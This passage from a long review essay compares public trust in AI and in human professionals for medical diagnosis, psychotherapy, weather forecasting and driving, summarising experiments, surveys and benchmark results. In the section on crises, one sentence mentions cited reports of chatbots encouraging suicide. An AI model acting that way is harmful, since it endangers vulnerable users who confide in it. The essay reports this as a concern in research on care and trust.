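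A doctor may neglect a patient's uniqueness as much as a program does. If no one has recorded that a patient on the lung ward is a singer, a program can't take that into account, but a doctor with ten minutes per patient may not know it either. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge found that people regard algorithms as a "black box" but mistakenly believe they understand how a doctor reaches a decision. Both beliefs make them less willing to use medical AI.

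### Someone to share the responsibility

Promberger and Baron (2006), in *Do patients trust computers?*, asked people to imagine deciding whether to have an operation. People were more likely to follow a recommendation from a physician than one from a computer program. They also said they would feel less responsible if they followed a recommendation than if they went against it, especially when the recommendation came from a physician.

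A recommendation can therefore help a patient by being right and by making the decision easier to live with. Someone who thinks a program is as accurate as her surgeon could still want to hear "I think you should have this done" from the surgeon. Tailoring the program to her circumstances would address uniqueness neglect but would not satisfy this wish.

The experiment doesn't show that the wish to share responsibility caused people to prefer the physician. The two could be correlated because people who trust physicians more may also feel more entitled to rely on them. The scenarios were also imaginary, and the computer programs people knew in 2006 were much less capable than today's.

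### Doctors who consult a computer

People seem to care whether their doctor gets help from a computer, which suggests that having a human in charge is not their main concern. American Medical News (2013) reported an experiment by Victoria Shaffer of the University of Missouri and her colleagues, in which people rated doctors in hypothetical scenarios. They rated doctors who used computerized help with a diagnosis lower than doctors who worked unaided, but rated doctors who consulted a specialist virtually the same as the unaided ones.

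Patients don't seem to object to a doctor who needs help. Shaffer said "it was just the computerized piece that bothered them" and that the reason was unclear.

The effect was still there twelve years later in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2025). In this study, 1,276 US adults saw advertisements for family doctors and rated the doctors from 1 to 5. Some advertisements didn't mention AI, while others said the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment.

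| Advertisement | Competent | Trustworthy | Empathic | Would make an appointment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No mention of AI | 3.85 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 3.61 |
| AI for administration | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| AI for diagnosis | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.82 | 3.16 |
| AI for treatment | 3.58 | 3.61 | 3.72 | 3.15 |

Every mention of AI lowered every rating, and the effects of the three kinds of AI use didn't differ significantly. Mentioning AI for administration alone lowered willingness to make an appointment by 0.29 points, about two thirds of the 0.45-point fall for diagnosis. Software that books appointments can't misdiagnose anyone or overlook what is special about a patient, so some of the reaction must be to AI in general, or to a doctor who advertises it. The researchers didn't test an advertisement for another technology, such as a new ultrasound machine, which might also have put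 people off.

What an AI does in a consultation, and when the doctor looks at its output, can matter a great deal. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked people in Germany to imagine four visits to an eye doctor. For some participants, the AI only highlighted features in retinal images, while for others it also suggested a diagnosis. The doctor looked at the AI's output either together with the images or after making an independent assessment. The table gives average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, from the second of their two studies, which had 570 participants.

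| How the doctor used AI | Trust in the decision | Worry that the provider overlooks my circumstances | Willingness to follow the advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 5.17 | 2.93 | 5.54 |
| Highlighted features, seen with the images | 5.51 | 2.79 | 5.89 |
| Highlighted features, seen afterwards | 5.54 | 2.89 | 5.84 |
| Suggested diagnosis, seen with the images | 4.87 | 3.46 | 5.38 |
| Suggested diagnosis, seen afterwards | 5.35 | 3.07 | 5.67 |

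People trusted the doctor's decision more when the AI highlighted features than when the doctor used no AI, although the first study had found no such gain. Trust fell below the no-AI level when the AI suggested a diagnosis before the doctor had formed one, but not when the suggestion came afterward.

As in the capability ratings, people distinguish between reading a scan and making a diagnosis. Their comments suggest that this distinction reflects worry about the doctor's independence as much as about the machine's ability. Many feared that a tired or busy doctor would simply repeat what the AI had suggested, and one wanted the doctor to "not be primed by the AI's suggestion".

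The participants were mostly women and their average age was 25, which is young for glaucoma. In the second study, the researchers excluded 189 of 850 respondents for misremembering how the doctor had used the AI, but including them did not change the results. The evidence on uniqueness neglect is a little weaker, because its rise in the first study was not significant when the researchers included the people who had misremembered.

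### The same advice with a different label

Doctors and machines usually give different advice, so a preference for one could reflect the quality of the advice. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) removed that difference by giving everyone the same answers to patients' questions on topics such as giving up smoking, colonoscopy and acid reflux. ChatGPT had drafted the answers and a physician had checked and edited them. The researchers told participants that the answers came from a physician, an AI, or both.

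In the first study of 1,050 people, those who saw the physician label rated the advice as more reliable (Cohen's d = 0.28) and more empathic (d = 0.27) than those who saw the AI label. With differences of this size, a randomly chosen person from the physician group would give a higher rating than one from the AI group about 58 times in 100. The label didn't affect how easy people found the advice to understand.

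The second study, with 1,230 people representative of the UK population, showed the same pattern and added a question about following the advice. People were less willing to follow it if they thought AI had been involved (d of at least 0.31). But similar shares saved a link to the service they thought had produced the advice (19.3% for the physician and 18.5% for the AI). Since saving a link requires no commitment, this is better evidence of curiosity than of trust.

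Uniqueness neglect probably doesn't fully explain these results. Participants imagined being a stranger who had asked a single question, so there was little about themselves for a machine to overlook.

People don't seem to dislike what the AI writes. Digital Health Insights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025) describes a test in which 300 people rated medical advice without knowing who had written it. They found the AI's advice more trustworthy, valid and satisfying than the doctors', even when it was wrong. If readers can't spot bad advice from the text, it's reasonable for them to care about its source, though this protects them only if they're right about which source is more accurate.

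People also judge health advice by its content, not only by its source. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 US adults advice labeled as coming from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. People found the human nurse's advice the most credible, but whether the advice fitted common sense mattered about as much as the source, and sometimes more. Advice to go to the emergency room with chest discomfort seemed more credible than accurate advice to treat it as acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely. The gap in credibility between intuitive and counterintuitive advice was larger for chest pain than for a question about diet.

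People may find reassurance especially hard to accept from a machine. The American Marketing Association's *Patients Trust AI More When the News Is Bad* describes five studies in which people were less willing to follow an AI's recommendation when the diagnosis was good news, such as that their symptoms needed no medical care. Wrongly accepting good news may leave a disease untreated, while wrongly accepting a warning usually just leads to more tests. This could explain why willingness to follow the advice varied so little among Schaffernak and colleagues' participants, since every visit to the eye doctor they imagined ended with a worrying result.

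### When people accept a machine

Adding a doctor removes the resistance in some studies but not in others. Longoni and colleagues found that it disappeared when AI supported a human's decision. HealthExec's *Consumer acceptance of medical AI coming into focus* describes a Technical University of Munich study in which 452 American volunteers were as inclined to follow treatment instructions from a physician with AI as from a physician alone, and much less inclined to follow AI alone. But in the 2024 labelling experiments, Reis and colleagues found that people trusted advice from a physician and AI together no more than advice from AI alone.

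In the Munich experiment, human expertise was central to the diagnosis and the recommendation, whereas in the second labelling study a chatbot produced the joint advice and a doctor revised it. People may want a doctor to make the judgment, and be less reassured when a doctor only checks it. This is a guess, because the experiments differ in other ways too, but it fits the eye-doctor study, in which people were happier when the doctor judged first.

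AJMC, a US journal on managed care, reports that patients in five studies on skin cancer had more confidence in a dermatologist's diagnosis than in one made solely by AI, and that most preferred AI to work alongside the dermatologist. In a Dutch survey covered in the European Medical Journal's *AI Skin Cancer Detection Apps Gain Value with Dermatologist Input*, people were willing to pay more for an AI app if a dermatologist was involved remotely. They would pay the most, a median of €50, to see a dermatologist in person.

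*Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (Castelo and Ward, 2021) found that women were about 10 points less comfortable than men, on a 100-point scale, with relying on AI for medical diagnosis. Social conservatives were also somewhat less comfortable. But gender, politics, age, income and education together explained only about 5% of the differences in comfort between people. The political finding may be out of date, since the Rutgers surveys found that Republicans had overtaken Democrats in confidence in AI by 2026.

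Distrust of medicine may matter more. Landrum and colleagues found that people who were more sceptical of medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent and the human nurse as less competent. They cite research linking such scepticism to having no insurance or regular doctor and to avoiding medical visits. So some of the people most open to a machine may be those who seldom see a doctor, because they can't afford to or don't want to.

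Access could change the preference for other patients as well. Most of these experiments present a doctor and a machine as if both were immediately available. Someone facing a six-month wait for a dermatologist may reasonably choose a machine now, even if she thinks it is worse. In the Dutch survey, people's beliefs about how accessible health care is influenced their answers.

Longoni and colleagues also expect many people to prefer an algorithm for testing or treating a stigmatized condition, such as a sexually transmitted disease. These patients may be glad that no person is examining them.

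## Why people trust humans with mental illness and psychotherapy

Diagnosing mental illness came last of the thirteen tasks that Langer and colleagues asked about, and psychotherapy ranks near the bottom in polls. In YouGov's 2023 survey, 46% of Americans expected AI to be worse than professionals at psychotherapy and 16% expected it to be better. These results are surprising if embarrassment makes machines more attractive, because many people hide a mental illness even from their families.

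People may have different reasons for doubting a machine that diagnoses mental illness and one that provides psychotherapy. A diagnosis is a judgment about someone's inner state, and it is right or wrong no matter who makes it. Psychotherapy is a relationship that can last for years, and a client may value it partly because of who the therapist is.

### Judging what someone feels

No scan or blood test shows that somebody is depressed the way an X-ray shows a broken arm, so a psychiatrist has to ask about symptoms. The diagnostic manual that American psychiatrists use requires at least five of nine symptoms, such as low mood, poor sleep and loss of interest, during the same two weeks. A machine can easily count these symptoms, but it's harder to decide whether a man who has slept badly since his wife died is ill or grieving, or whether a woman who insists she is fine is telling the truth.

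Langer and colleagues' respondents rated machines 0.65 points lower at diagnosing mental illness than at making medical diagnoses in general. They rated machines only 0.12 points lower at diagnosing mental illness than at evaluating job interviews, a difference small enough that another sample could easily reverse it. Psychiatric assessments and job interviews have little in common except that one person judges another by talking with them. People seem to doubt that a machine can do this, and that doubt lowers the rating more than the medical setting does.

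Enthusiasm for technology makes little difference. The researchers measured each respondent's affinity for technology on a scale from 1 to 6, and the average was 3.02. Each extra point was associated with ratings about 0.14 higher across the thirteen tasks. At that rate, someone who scored 6 would give a machine about 2.35 for diagnosing mental illness, where 3 means as good as a human. This estimate assumes affinity matters equally for every task, which the researchers didn't test.

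People's doubt about machines was reasonable at the time of the ratings, because few people had met a machine that could hold a conversation. Most experiments since have dealt with comfort and advice, so they are better evidence about psychotherapy than about diagnosis.

### Thinking jobs and feeling jobs

In psychology, mind perception means attributing mental capacities to another being or to a machine. Psychologists usually distinguish agency, the capacity to think, plan and act, from experience, the capacity to sense and feel. According to *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026), people sometimes see AI as highly competent at analysis but consistently attribute much less feeling to it than to humans.

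The two researchers measured this gap in February 2025 by asking 199 employed US adults how much they expected humans and AI systems to have various capacities, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Humans scored 6.41 and AI scored 2.69 for empathy, which covered feeling concern, feeling sorry for people and understanding how they feel.

*Botsourcing and Outsourcing* (2014), by Adam Waytz and Michael Norton, found that people were more comfortable with robots taking over jobs that require thinking than jobs that require feeling. They were also more comfortable with a robot in a job that requires feeling if it seemed able to convey emotion. Psychotherapy clearly requires feeling, unlike weather forecasting.

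The argument that a machine can't understand feelings because it can't have them works only if understanding a feeling requires being able to have it. That is doubtful, since a midwife who has never given birth can recognise labour pain and know what to do about it. Researchers therefore distinguish between recognising what someone feels (cognitive empathy), feeling it with them (emotional empathy) and wanting to help (motivational empathy). A machine with no feelings might still be capable of cognitive empathy.

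Chatbot users seem to make a similar distinction. In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants described the chatbot's empathy as "programmed". Most thought it differed from human empathy mainly in resonating and caring, which roughly correspond to the second and third parts. One said you "fake yourself into believing that they really do have empathy" because it is more comforting. Some objected that a chatbot blends many people's experiences, while a friend can draw on her own.

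### Whether a therapist has to feel

In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed the public and AI researchers about subjective experience in AI (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). The respondents were a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults, and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The survey defined subjective experience as having one's own point of view, from which one perceives things and feels pleasure or pain.

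Respondents judged which tasks an AI would need subjective experience to do as well as, or better than, a skilled human. One task was to "serve as a therapist, providing emotional support and guidance to people". Respondents could answer that it requires subjective experience, that it doesn't, or that they didn't know. The question didn't measure whether they thought an AI could be a therapist. About half of each sample saw it.

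| Task | Public: needs subjective experience (%) | AI researchers (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serving as a therapist | 68 | 43 |
| Acting as a fair judge | 61 | 33 |
| Writing a book that makes you empathise deeply with its characters | 56 | 34 |
| Teaching | 38 | 23 |
| Chatting online without the other person noticing it is an AI | 31 | 21 |
| Developing an important scientific theory | 31 | 25 |
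| Writing a bestselling novel | 26 | 16 |
| Accumulating vast wealth | 20 | 10 |

Of the thirteen tasks on the list, therapy was the one that the public and AI researchers most often said requires subjective experience. Among the public, 26% said it doesn't, compared with 52% of AI researchers.

About a quarter of people surveyed thought that an AI would need to have feelings to write a bestseller, but more than half thought so for a book that makes the reader empathise. The survey made the same comparison for songs and films, and each time the share was more than 20 percentage points higher when the work had to move the listener or viewer. People seem to believe that affecting someone's emotions requires having emotions.

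Among the public, 68% said that a therapist needs subjective experience, and 64% said that an AI could pass for a human in an online chat without it. At least 32% (68 + 64 − 100) must therefore hold both views. These people think a machine could pass for a human in a chat and still not be as good a therapist as a skilled human.

The public also doubted that any existing machine could feel. Half of those who estimated the chance that an AI with subjective experience existed in 2024 put it at 5% or less, and the median estimate for 2034 was 30%. Anyone who thinks that therapy requires feeling and that machines don't feel will conclude that a machine can't match a skilled therapist, however fluent it becomes.

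### The same words with a different label

If caring is part of what makes comfort work, the same words should comfort people less when they think a machine wrote them. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) tested this in *AI can help people feel heard*. People described a difficult situation in their lives and received a reply from either a human or Microsoft's Bing Chat. The researchers told them that the reply came from a human or from an AI, sometimes falsely.

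In an experiment by Yin and colleagues, a chatbot's replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but any reply made people feel less heard if they believed it came from an AI. The two effects roughly cancelled out. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports that people felt equally heard by the human and the AI when the labels were accurate.

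In the nine studies of *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) showed 6,282 participants replies to people's emotional situations. An AI wrote all the replies, and only the label varied. People found the replies more empathic and supportive when the label said "human", and they felt better after reading them. The gap appeared across different reply lengths, delays and AI models. It came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them, which fits the interviews with chatbot users.

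People also rated a "human" reply lower if they suspected that AI had helped with it. This could become a problem for human therapists who write to clients between sessions. Anat Perry, one of the researchers, worries more broadly in European Friends of the Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* that if people assume AI wrote every message, messages may stop seeming sincere.

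Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found a much weaker effect. In the first of their two experiments, 641 people each rated five pieces of advice to a friend facing a break-up. Humans wrote half of the texts in the pool, and GPT-4 wrote the other half. One group believed that humans had written everything they read, another believed that an AI had, and a third had no information about who wrote the texts. The table shows the first two groups' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

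| Rating | Human text, human label | Human text, AI label | AI text, human label | AI text, AI label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfied with the advice | 3.64 | 3.52 | 4.13 | 3.91 |
| Author detects the friend's emotions | 3.58 | 3.54 | 4.18 | 3.98 |
| Author seems to have felt something similar | 3.46 | 3.31 | 3.34 | 3.23 |
| Author is motivated to engage with the friend | 3.96 | 3.86 | 4.32 | 4.13 |

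The AI label lowered the rating in all eight comparisons, by 0.14 points on average. None of these effects met the researchers' strict threshold for significance, but their consistency suggests a small penalty rather than none. With accurate labels, the AI's advice still scored higher than the human advice on every measure except having felt something similar, on which the human advice scored 0.23 points higher.

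The penalty may have been small because Festor and colleagues' participants read advice to somebody else. Rubin and colleagues' participants read replies to their own troubles, which is closer to therapy. Festor and colleagues also picked the 50 most human-sounding GPT-4 texts, so some participants may not have believed the AI label.

These experiments show that people value a kind message less when they think it comes from a machine, and that how much less depends on the setting. None of them involved a therapist or a course of treatment. Over a relationship of months, the difference might grow because the client comes to rely on being cared for, or shrink because the client gets used to the machine.

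### Crises, secrets and blame

A therapist sometimes has to notice that a client is thinking of suicide, ask about it, and call for help. People may want a human therapist because they fear a machine would miss such a crisis, and Festor and colleagues cite reports of chatbots encouraging suicide. But research on comfort has hardly tested this. Raveendhran and Foulk studied only minor slights, such as a rude remark at work, and say that their results may not extend to serious emotional problems. The best evidence is indirect. In an experiment by Filiz and colleagues, students chose a more accurate algorithm less often when failure would be more serious.

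*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) reports a German survey whose topics included privacy and responsibility. The researchers asked 1,100 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 things AI might do within ten years. Each person rated 15 of them, including how likely each was and whether it would be good or bad if it happened. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100, with 0 as neutral.

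| Within ten years, AI... | Likely? Public / experts | Good or bad? Public / experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| carries out medical diagnoses | +47 / +79 | +16 / +61 |
| serves as a conversation partner in elderly care | +34 / +65 | +18 / +30 |
| knows my secrets | +18 / +53 | −46 / −50 |
| can recognise, understand and empathise with emotions | −4 / +8 | −15 / +13 |
| has a sense of responsibility | −41 / −30 | −15 / +7 |
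| helps us to have better relationships | −46 / 0 | −32 / +6 |

Experts were usually more favourable to AI than the public, though only about 25 of them rated each item, so their figures are rough. One exception was the idea of an AI that knows people's secrets, which both groups strongly disliked. Psychotherapy depends on telling secrets. A human therapist has a professional duty to keep them, whereas a client may not know who can read what he types into an app.

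Privacy can't be the main reason for preferring a human to an AI, at least among students. In a survey for *A Hybrid AI-Assisted Framework for Anxiety Support*, 55% of university students who had seen a demonstration of an AI system for anxiety said they would prefer talking to a real person, but only 24% said they would be uncomfortable sharing personal information with an AI therapist. Even if all the uncomfortable students preferred a person, that leaves 31% of the students who preferred one without being uncomfortable about sharing.

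The public and the experts in Germany thought it unlikely that AI would have a sense of responsibility within ten years. If a therapist misses the signs of a crisis, the patient's family can ask her why and her licensing body can investigate, whereas the family of someone who confided in a chatbot would have to ask a company. Promberger and Baron found that people felt less responsible for a decision about surgery when they followed a physician's recommendation. Someone deciding whether to leave a marriage or come off medication may want the same relief, but the study was about surgery, so applying its finding to psychotherapy is a guess.

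### Nobody to look down on you

The belief that machines don't feel can also make them more attractive, perhaps because people don't expect a machine without feelings to despise them. Raveendhran and Foulk's 199 respondents rated humans much more likely than AI to disapprove of people and form bad impressions of them (6.20 versus 3.76 on a seven-point scale).

To test this, the researchers asked 600 people to imagine that they worked in a university bookshop and had arrived late because of a traffic jam. They listened to a recording of a rude supervisor, wrote about how it made them feel, and then heard a supportive message. Everyone heard the same message, but half believed it came from a coworker and half believed it came from an AI. On a scale from 1 to 5, fear of being judged averaged 3.45 in the coworker group and 3.00 in the AI group, and anxiety averaged 3.73 and 3.19.

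A coworker might gossip, so in a second experiment some of the 1,099 participants believed that the message came from a stranger on a support hotline. Their fear of being judged averaged 3.12, compared with 2.80 among those who believed it came from an AI, so the AI had an advantage even over a stranger. In a third experiment, 448 people described their own bad encounters and received live support from a human or an AI. Again, those who talked to the AI were less afraid of being judged and felt better than those who talked to a human.

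These results are compatible with Rubin and colleagues' finding that people felt better after a reply labelled as human, because the two teams asked about different feelings. Someone can feel both less cared for by a machine and less exposed to it. Which feeling matters more probably depends on the problem. Bereaved people have little to be ashamed of, and most want to feel that somebody shares their loss. A man who has relapsed into drinking may mainly want to tell the story without watching a listener react.

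Stigma can also discourage people from using AI. Raveendhran and Foulk cite research by Dang and Liu, who found that people see those who seek advice from AI as less human, especially in their capacity for emotion. Someone embarrassed to see a therapist may be just as embarrassed to admit confiding in a chatbot, though chatbot use is easier to hide.

Langer and colleagues asked who does the job better, so shame about mental illness doesn't raise the machine's rank. A respondent could think a psychiatrist is far better at diagnosing depression and still prefer to admit their symptoms to a program first.

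### Cost, waiting and the young

Many people can't afford a therapist or have to wait months to see one, as with dermatologists. For them, a machine is useful if it is better than no therapy, even if it is worse than a human therapist.

In the survey of university students, only 24% thought an AI therapist could understand their emotions, but 59% thought it could be useful, and 59% said they would use AI support if it were free. So at least 35% thought an AI therapist could be useful without agreeing that it could understand them, and at least 14% were willing to use free AI support even though they preferred a real person. The students had just watched a demonstration of the system, which may have made their answers more favorable. Their answers are not evidence of what older people or people with severe illness think.

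*From promise to practice*, a review of AI in mental health care in the Middle East and North Africa, similarly reports that users of such tools value anonymity and getting help at any hour. More than half of a group of highly educated Turkish participants favoured AI therapy for discussing sensitive topics and for its accessibility, but worried about empathy and data security. According to the review, attitudes to these tools also predict their use more strongly among people in distress.

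Festor and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 52% of Americans aged 13 to 17 regularly used AI as a conversation partner, and another in which a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support. The two figures don't measure a gap between generations, because the countries and questions differ, and teenagers' conversations with a chatbot may not be about emotional support. The figures also don't show that people rate AI above a therapist, since teenagers may simply have a chatbot on their phone and no therapist.

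Festor and colleagues report that participants in an experiment by Rubin and colleagues were willing to wait significantly longer for a human reply rather than accept an immediate one from an AI. But waiting for a message in an experiment is much easier than waiting months for treatment while depressed.

### Worse, or unwanted however good

People may reject a machine because they think it would do worse than a person, or because they wouldn't want one no matter how well it did. To tell these reasons apart, researchers need to study people who have seen the machine do well and can still choose whether to use it.

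*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies on a closely related question. In the first three, participants imagined a series of situations, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died. For each one, they chose a reply from a deck accurately labeled "HUMAN" or "AI", then rated it on questions such as whether it made them feel cared for. In the fourth study, people described six situations from their own lives, chose who should respond to each, and later received real replies to up to two of them.

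| Study | People | Human chosen (% of choices) | Chose the human most of the time (%) | Chose the AI most of the time (%) | AI's lead in ratings (7-point scale) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: imagined, replies by student assistants | 152 | 57 | 61 | 25 | 0.89 |
| 2: imagined, replies by student assistants | 196 | 58 | 69 | 16 | 0.84 |
| 3: imagined, specially selected human replies | 195 | 62 | 72 | 11 | 0.21 |
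| 4: own situations, replies by online volunteers | 148 | 58 | 48 | 26 | 0.26 |

In every study, people preferred human replies but rated the AI's replies higher. The table shows the AI's lead on feeling heard, except for the first study, where it shows the lead on overall quality. The lead shrank in the third study, where the human replies came from trained crisis responders and from other people whose replies had earned high empathy ratings, and a good therapist might well have closed it.

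The preference for humans seems to persist after people see the quality of the AI's replies, since participants in the first three studies kept choosing after reading replies from both. But the preference is mild. Only 5 of the 152 people in the first study, none of the 196 in the second, and 13 of the 195 in the third never chose the AI. Curiosity may explain some of this, because participants were only imagining their grief and risked nothing by trying the AI. In the fourth study, where the troubles were real, 119 of the 140 people who came back to rate their replies had chosen each source at least once, so at most 21 (15%) refused the AI all six times.

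The ratings may also favor the AI, because people rated it only when they had chosen it and may have saved it for situations that suited it. Its replies did not reliably feel more authentic than high-quality human replies or make people feel more connected to the responder, and those may be the qualities people look for in a therapist.

One common explanation for the preference is that human empathy takes effort, which shows that you matter to someone. Wenger and colleagues found that people valued replies more when they thought the responder had made an effort. But they thought the AI had made more effort than the humans, so perceived effort can't explain why they chose humans.

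In the three studies in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, by contrast, most participants chose to share an emotional experience with a chatbot. They were choosing whom to tell, while Wenger and colleagues' participants were choosing whose reply to receive. People may find it easier to confide in a machine and still prefer to hear the answer from a person. In both sets of studies, a substantial minority made the other choice, so the public has no single preference.

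Whether a machine therapist is worse than a human one or merely unwanted also depends partly on what counts as good therapy. If it means fewer symptoms after twelve weeks, a machine could be better, and anyone who still refused it would be averse to machines in the strict sense. But a machine that doesn't care about the patient is worse by definition if good therapy includes being cared about, whatever its effect on symptoms. The 68% who told Dreksler and colleagues that a therapist needs subjective experience may have meant either that a machine without it would get worse results or that what the machine provided wouldn't really be therapy.

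A diagnosis of bipolar disorder can be correct even if whoever makes it doesn't care about the patient. People seem to prefer psychiatrists for diagnosis more because they think machines are worse at it than because they object to using machines. Respondents were rating ability, and in other areas of medicine people usually chose the machine once they knew that it was much more accurate. None of these studies offered people a choice between a psychiatrist and a program they knew was more accurate at diagnosing mental illness, so some might still refuse the program.

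The German survey also suggests that people's objections aren't only about ability. The public disliked the prospect of an AI that can empathise with emotions (−15), even though the question asked them to assume it had come true. Yet they welcomed AI as a conversation partner in elderly care (+18), their second-highest rating among the 71 developments, after AI improving our health. They may have been picturing an old person with nobody else to talk to.

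## How the beliefs compare with measured performance

Researchers can check whether a machine beats a human at a task only if they can find out the right answer. They can check a weather forecast by the next day, but they may never learn whether a psychiatric patient was depressed or grieving. The evidence is therefore strongest near the top of the public's ranking and weakest near the bottom. Machines have also improved a great deal since Langer and colleagues' respondents rated them, so a rating that was fair at the time may be wrong now.

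### Weather

Computers have calculated weather forecasts since the 1950s by solving equations for how air, heat and moisture move through the atmosphere. Few people doubt that a program forecasts next Tuesday's weather better than a person without a computer. But a professional forecaster adjusts the output of several such programs, perhaps because she knows that they predict too little fog in her valley. A program beats her only if her adjustments make its forecast worse on average.

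Baars and Mass (2005), in *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Compared to Operational, Consensus, and Weighted Model Output Statistics*, compared a year of official US weather forecasts with an automatic average of several programs' output. The average matched or beat the human forecasters at nearly every location. The forecasters did best on the first day ahead and when temperatures were far from normal for the season.

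Newer weather programs learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another, instead of solving the equations of atmospheric physics. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price et al., 2025) compared Google DeepMind's GenCast with the leading conventional system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. GenCast was more accurate on 97% of 1,320 measures, such as the temperature at a given height a given number of days ahead.

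Hurricane forecasts allow a comparison between people and machines, because forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center study the tracks that computer models predict for each storm and then publish their own. In the 2025 Atlantic season, Google DeepMind's hurricane model had smaller track errors than the official forecasts, according to Ars Technica's *Google's new weather model impressed during its first hurricane season* (2025). Its five-day forecasts were off by about 165 nautical miles on average, compared with about 360 for the main conventional US model. The human forecasters could see DeepMind's track before they published theirs. Their forecasts were probably less accurate because they also gave weight to models that turned out to be worse, which was sensible in the DeepMind model's first season.

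The public is right about weather forecasting, and if anything too cautious. In August 2025, only 48% of YouGov's respondents expected AI to be better than professionals at predicting weather patterns in ten years.

### Driving

In Gallup's May 2026 survey, about 61% of Americans thought AI was worse than a person at driving. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, calculated that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would be over the same distance. The comparison covered more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Fortune reported that November.

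There is much less evidence on deaths. A little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven in the US, so average drivers would be involved in about three deaths over the distance Waymo's cars covered. With so few expected, one death more or less would change the comparison a lot.

Many people think they drive better than average, and some are right, since the average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. But a driver would need an injury crash rate below a fifth of the average to beat Waymo's cars, and few people can be confident theirs is that low.

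Gallup's respondents may have had machines other than robotaxis in mind. A Waymo car carries expensive sensors and drives in cities that the company has chosen and mapped. Its safety record in Phoenix doesn't contradict someone in rural Minnesota who doubts that software could drive her own car through snow. The belief that AI drives worse than a person is out of date for robotaxis on city streets, but whether it holds for driving in general is still an open question.

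### Diagnosing physical illness

Langer and colleagues' respondents rated machines below humans at medical diagnosis, as did YouGov's in August 2025 when asked about the present. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published the results of a demanding test in *Science*.

Most earlier tests gave the AI all of a patient's symptoms and results at once, often with multiple-choice answers. The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) has to work through a case step by step. It simulates a panel of clinical experts who discuss the case, according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). It decides what to ask about the patient's history and which tests to order, then revises its working diagnosis as the answers come back.

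The researchers tested the system on 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and on a group of ordinary emergency cases. The table gives the share of correct diagnoses, as reported in EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very hard, physicians had textbooks and online references | 83% | 36% |
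| Very hard, physicians had no references | 83% | 22% |
| Typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians' scores depended heavily on the help they were allowed. In 2025, Microsoft tested an earlier version of the system against 21 American and British generalists who couldn't consult books, search engines or colleagues. The physicians diagnosed 19.9% of the cases correctly and the system 85%, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, which made the system about four times as accurate. In the 2026 study, it was about 3.8 times as accurate as physicians without references and 2.3 times as accurate as physicians with them. A team of specialists would presumably have narrowed the gap further, but Microsoft compared the system only with individual physicians.

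The journal's cases also favour a machine with knowledge of many diseases, because journals publish cases that are rare or confusing, and a generalist may never have seen the disease in question. On the emergency cases, the machine's lead fell from 47 percentage points to 33, which is still very large. The researchers estimated the cost of the tests, and a version of MAI-DxO designed to save money still scored 81% on the hard cases, so the machine did not win by ordering every test available.

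In a simulation, if the system asks whether the patient's abdomen is tender, the case file supplies an answer that a doctor found by pressing on it. A real patient might also forget a symptom or play it down. Every one of the hard journal cases ends in a disease, so they can't be used to measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will talk to the system and physicians will assess them independently.

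Another study in *Science* used records of real emergency patients. An OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). There were 76 patients, so the difference was about nine patients. The model was o1, which OpenAI first released in 2024 (Rock-Torcivia, *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians*, 2026).

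AI does less well early in a case. Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues found that language models were highly accurate at the final diagnosis but poorer at the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that might explain the symptoms (HealthDay, *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis*, 2026). Doctors use that list to decide what to rule out, so if a model omits a dangerous condition, the test that would reveal it may never be ordered.

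The belief that machines are worse than doctors at diagnosis is out of date if diagnosis means working out from the evidence which disease a patient has. If it also includes examining patients and noticing what they leave out, researchers haven't yet properly compared machines with doctors.

### Diagnosing mental illness

No scan or blood test can settle whether someone is depressed, so researchers usually check a psychiatric diagnosis against another clinician's, and clinicians often disagree.

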